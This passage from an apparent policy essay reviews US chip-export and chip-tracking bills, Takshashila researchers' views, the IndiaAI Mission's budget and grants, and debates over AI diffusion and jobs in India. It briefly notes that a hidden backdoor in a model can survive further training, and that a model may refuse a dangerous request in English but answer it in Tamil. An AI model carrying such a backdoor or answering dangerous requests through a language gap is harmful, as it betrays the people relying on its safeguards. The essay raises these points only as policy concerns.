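The objection about autonomy is stronger. Under the bill, an Indian company could own a chip outright and still have to prove its location to a foreign government. Similar tracking may happen even without the law. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

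The authors were even more opposed to building limits on use into the chips themselves. They argued that such limits would restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones, while skilled attackers might bypass them. A government that can disable a chip also has far more power over its owner than one that can only track it. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that is close to what the authors feared. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to pass a check before it could connect.

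In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills, including the Act, for the annual defence bill. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Another bill in the group, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries' data centres.

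### The authors' alternative

Reddy and colleagues wanted to replace controls with a multilateral consensus "based on open standards and voluntary disclosure". They didn't explain who would disclose what, or why the US and China would agree. A month earlier, Reddy and Panicker's survey of AI governance had criticised non-binding summits and inconsistent company reporting. Voluntary disclosure would have the same problems, and it would not expose smuggling.

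They supported the proposal with a comparison to nuclear weapons, arguing that governments can slow the spread of ideas but not stop it. The comparison could equally support controls. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, yet only nine countries have one, partly because the material is hard to get. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They argued more convincingly that AI is mainly a civilian technology, so restricting it harms ordinary users far more than restricting enriched uranium does.

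### Kotasthane's 2026 brief

In April 2026, Kotasthane returned to the question in the brief that lists the changes in sales rules, but Panicker was not an author of that brief. Kotasthane argued that chip controls were yielding diminishing returns, though he conceded that they had perhaps gained the US two or three years in the most advanced chipmaking and that some Chinese companies were probably short of computing power. He thought restricting the best chipmaking machines might still make limited sense.

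He argued mainly that India gains from having several competing suppliers, because it buys chips and models from abroad and builds applications with them. For security reasons, India won't use Huawei's chips, but it can run Chinese open-weight models on other hardware. Kotasthane made an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, because a hidden backdoor in a model can survive further training. He also wrote that the framework would have capped India's imports at 50,000 H100 equivalents, but that limit applied to only one of the four routes.

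Kotasthane himself says India would get Chinese open models whether or not the US sold chips to China. His case for sales therefore rests on the claim that losing Chinese revenue would weaken Nvidia and give it less commercial reason to offer India reliable terms. But losing its Chinese customers seems at least as likely to give Nvidia more reason to look after its Indian ones.

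## Advice on India's AI spending and adoption, up to 2026

Panicker and Reddy have also written two pieces on India's own AI policy. A December 2024 newspaper article discusses how the government should spend its AI budget, and a September 2026 Takshashila paper discusses how to get more of the country to use AI.

In *Strengthening the IndiaAI mission*, a *Deccan Herald* article dated 11 December 2024, Reddy and Panicker advised the government to promote open-source AI, fund projects in ways that let the market judge their value, and pay for research on AI risks in Indian conditions. The cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission nine months earlier.

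### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. The IT ministry (MeitY) gave parliament the breakdown in December 2024, in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission*.

| Part | Rs crore | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | Access to at least 10,000 AI chips |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Indian models trained on Indian data |
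| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Support for AI start-ups at every stage |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | Fellowships, and data labs in smaller cities |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% | Tools for health, farming, disaster response and similar uses |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0% | Administration and contingency |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | Making public-sector data usable for AI |
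| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Research and tools for responsible AI |

Reddy had already written in a *Moneycontrol* column that the largest item, the plan for state-backed "sovereign AI" computing, needed a rethink. The column appears in the Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* listing.

The government doesn't buy most of these chips itself. Private cloud companies bid to supply them, and the Mission pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill, according to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance agency. A start-up with a bill of Rs 1 crore would pay at least Rs 60 lakh (Rs 6 million). This is already a kind of market test, because few people will pay 60% of the price for something they don't need.

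But the subsidy only makes computing power cheaper. A team that has enough computing power but lacks good speech recordings or engineers gets nothing from it. Funding based on the market's judgement of a whole project would let the team decide how to spend the money.

### Matching private money

The summary below the headline of *Strengthening the IndiaAI mission* (Deccan Herald, 2024) describes a grant fund for open-source AI "with 10x support on private funding raised". The fund would replace support for a single innovation centre or for start-ups that officials had picked. For example, if a group building an open speech model for Bhojpuri raised Rs 1 crore from a hospital chain, the government would presumably add Rs 10 crore.

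A generous match makes economic sense. Anyone can use an open model, including competitors of whoever paid for it, so private backers tend to spend less on open models than the models are worth to the country. Officials are also poor judges of which AI projects will succeed, and matching directs public money to projects that a backer has looked at closely before investing.

A ten-to-one ratio is a weak test because the backer covers only one-eleventh of the total, about 9%, and could reasonably support a project worth far less than it costs. A company could fund an open-source tool that mostly helps its own product and leave taxpayers with 91% of the bill. A less scrupulous founder could have a friend make the donation. A lower ratio, a cap on each grant, or a rule requiring several independent backers would help. Even then, private money is likely to go where there are paying customers,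 and a model for a language with few wealthy speakers might attract no backers.

The government instead chose the model builders itself. In September 2025 it awarded Rs 989 crore to BharatGen, a project led from IIT Bombay (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). That is about half of the Innovation Centre's original budget, and more than the Mission had set aside for all application development. BharatGen's model at the time, Param-1, was small, with 2.9 billion parameters. Under ten-to-one matching, the project would have had to raise nearly Rs 99 crore privately to get the same grant. A university project might well have failed to raise that much, and it's hard to say whether India would have been worse off as a result.

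Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, got subsidised access to about 4,000 chips instead of cash. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* reports that Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and matched or beat other models of its size. The world's best models have largely solved that test, so the score shows that Sarvam can build a competent mid-sized model, but one still well behind them.

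Sarvam also promised to release its Mission-backed models under permissive open-source licences, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. This partly matched Panicker and Reddy's advice on openness, though it came about through the kind of selection by officials that they had argued against. The government could have gone further at little cost by making open release a condition of every grant for building a model.

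### Research on risks in India

The budget supports the authors' case for more research on risk, since the Mission gave computing about 223 times as much money as Safe and Trusted AI. By 20 December 2024 it had picked eight Safe and Trusted AI projects, including work at the National Institute of Technology Raipur on bias in health-care systems and an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. Other projects, such as one on making a model forget part of its training data, would be much the same in any country.

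Some risks do need research in India. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Tamil, or a hiring tool may treat surnames as a sign of caste. Foreign developers have less reason to look for either problem. By February 2025 the government was setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute, a hub working with universities and companies, to do research on Indian datasets and on the country's social and linguistic diversity. NeGD describes the institute's remit in terms very close to the article's proposal of two months earlier, though there is no sign that the article prompted it.

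This agenda is narrower than research on whether people can control very capable AI. It fits the 2023 paper, which gave much more weight to bias and market power than to catastrophic risks.

### Spending since 2024

The Mission has done much better on chips than on spending. By the end of 2025 it had 38,000 chips, nearly four times the original target, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). But Deccan Herald reported that the government cut the Mission's 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and allotted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. Spending its full five-year budget would take an average of about Rs 2,074 crore a year.

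Because the Mission subsidises use, spending can stay low despite a large stock of chips if few people rent them. That would fit the April 2025 prediction by Panicker and his co-authors that much of the subsidised capacity would sit idle. Slow procurement or late bills could also explain the cut. Their colleague Goswami made a related complaint in the *Indian Express* in October 2026, under the headline *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results*.

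### The case for spreading AI use

Reddy and Panicker's *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion* came out on 30 September 2026. AI diffusion here means the spread of AI use through an economy and is unrelated to the US chip rule of almost the same name. The Takshashila Institution lists the paper on its AI page without a summary, so only the position in the title, that India should speed up diffusion, can safely be attributed to Reddy and Panicker.

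Pai, their director, had argued for diffusion in Mint in February 2025. He argued that AI, like electricity, changes every sector that adopts it, and that the gains compound, so early adopters could stay ahead for a long time. He also thought value would shift from building AI to using it much sooner than people had expected. He wanted policymakers to pay as much attention to how India adopts AI as to how it builds it.

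The Ministry of Finance has come to a similar view. Its *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey for 2025–26, argues that India is short of capital, computing capacity and energy, and that chasing scale for its own sake is "neither efficient nor necessary". The ministry prefers separate, bottom-up approaches for each sector.

How far India has to go in adopting AI depends on what one counts. An October 2026 article by Malu, Nath and Barik (2026) is headlined *India leads in AI adoption, but can it lead in AI expertise?* In a survey for its 2025 report, the consultancy EY found that 36% of Indian enterprises had budgeted for generative AI and begun investing, and another 24% were testing it. EY described enterprise adoption as very low. Both could be right, since millions of people can use a chatbot on their phones while their employers change nothing. The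 EY figures are also old by the standards of this technology.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. EY expected that small businesses would soon be able to use open-source models for a few thousand rupees a month. The think tank The Dialogue surveyed 308 people and organisations involved in Indian AI, and found that a shortage of skilled people and a lack of common data standards held them back more than market concentration did. They also relied heavily on open-source models, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). That may be part of the reason concentration worried them less. The survey's findings fit poorly with the 2023 paper's central focus on competition, but they support its call for common data standards.

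### An example from farming

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI’s Next Infrastructure Challenge* reports an example of AI diffusion in practice from Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, a service that advises farmers. The state of Maharashtra took nine months to build its system and get it working reliably. Ethiopia applied the lessons and took three months, and a version for animal husbandry with the dairy cooperative Amul took three weeks.

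If that pattern holds elsewhere, the first project in a sector deserves public money even when it looks expensive, because later projects can reuse its software and avoid its mistakes. The pattern would also be a reason to publish the code, so that the next state can build on it.

The three projects differed, though, because Amul already dealt with its dairy farmers every day, which a state government starting a new service does not. The figures also measure how long the systems took to set up, but not how many farmers followed the advice or whether it raised their incomes. A ministry would need to know both before paying for a fourth project.

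### Should India build its own AI?

Many people think diffusion isn't enough. Anirudh Suri argued in a February 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that India must fill gaps in talent, data and research if it wants to lead in AI. He wrote that India would have to attract and keep top researchers, and to build up public data in Indian languages because global technology companies hold most of the data Indians produce.

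S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said in Outlook Business' *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan* that officials initially debated whether to build an Indian model or to rely on open-source ones and focus on applications. They came to agree that open-source models were essential but that India also needed its own model to represent the country properly and give it long-term resilience.

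Panicker and Reddy's closest answer to the worry about resilience is their long-standing support for open models. A downloaded model can't be cut off from abroad, so adapting one to Indian languages addresses much of that worry at a small fraction of the cost of training a large model.

This advice assumes that companies, at present mainly Chinese ones, will keep releasing good open models. Two weeks before the diffusion paper, Reddy and Kotasthane published an article in *The Hindu* headlined *China's open AI advantage may not last forever*. If the releases stopped, India would keep the models it had, but they would fall steadily further behind. Some ability to train models at home is useful insurance against that, and a mid-sized model like Sarvam's may be enough to keep the skills in the country.

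The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Adapting a foreign model takes skilled people and good data in Indian languages, as training a new one does, so most of what Suri asks for would also help diffusion. On a Carnegie podcast, the technology executive Debjani Ghosh called the choice between frontier research and diffusion the wrong debate and said India had to do both. That is true of talent and data, but less so of money. The BharatGen grant was almost five times the Mission's whole budget for datasets, and money spent on training one large model can't also pay for farm advice or cleaner hospital records.

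### Jobs

Others disagree with the advice to "accelerate". An essay in The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* warns India not to "sleepwalk into AI adoption" and argues that markets dominated by a few companies should not set the technology's course. It also argues that many potential users are reluctant because they aren't sure AI is worth having, which is a reason to test tools before subsidising them.

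Job losses are the more pressing worry in India, where a large industry sells routine coding, testing and customer support to foreign companies. According to the Deccan Herald article on the Mission's budget, firms that delay adopting AI to protect jobs may get stuck with low productivity, but automating too quickly may push workers into worse-paid services faster than the economy can absorb them.

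Other Takshashila researchers argued in the institution's *AI Adoption* (2024) that AI would transform work in every sector but that mass unemployment was unlikely in the near future if employers adopted it responsibly. One of their reasons was that adoption is slow, because employers have to pay for new systems, change how they work and assess the risks. A policy of accelerating diffusion would remove some of those delays, so its supporters need a different reason to think displaced workers will find new jobs in time.
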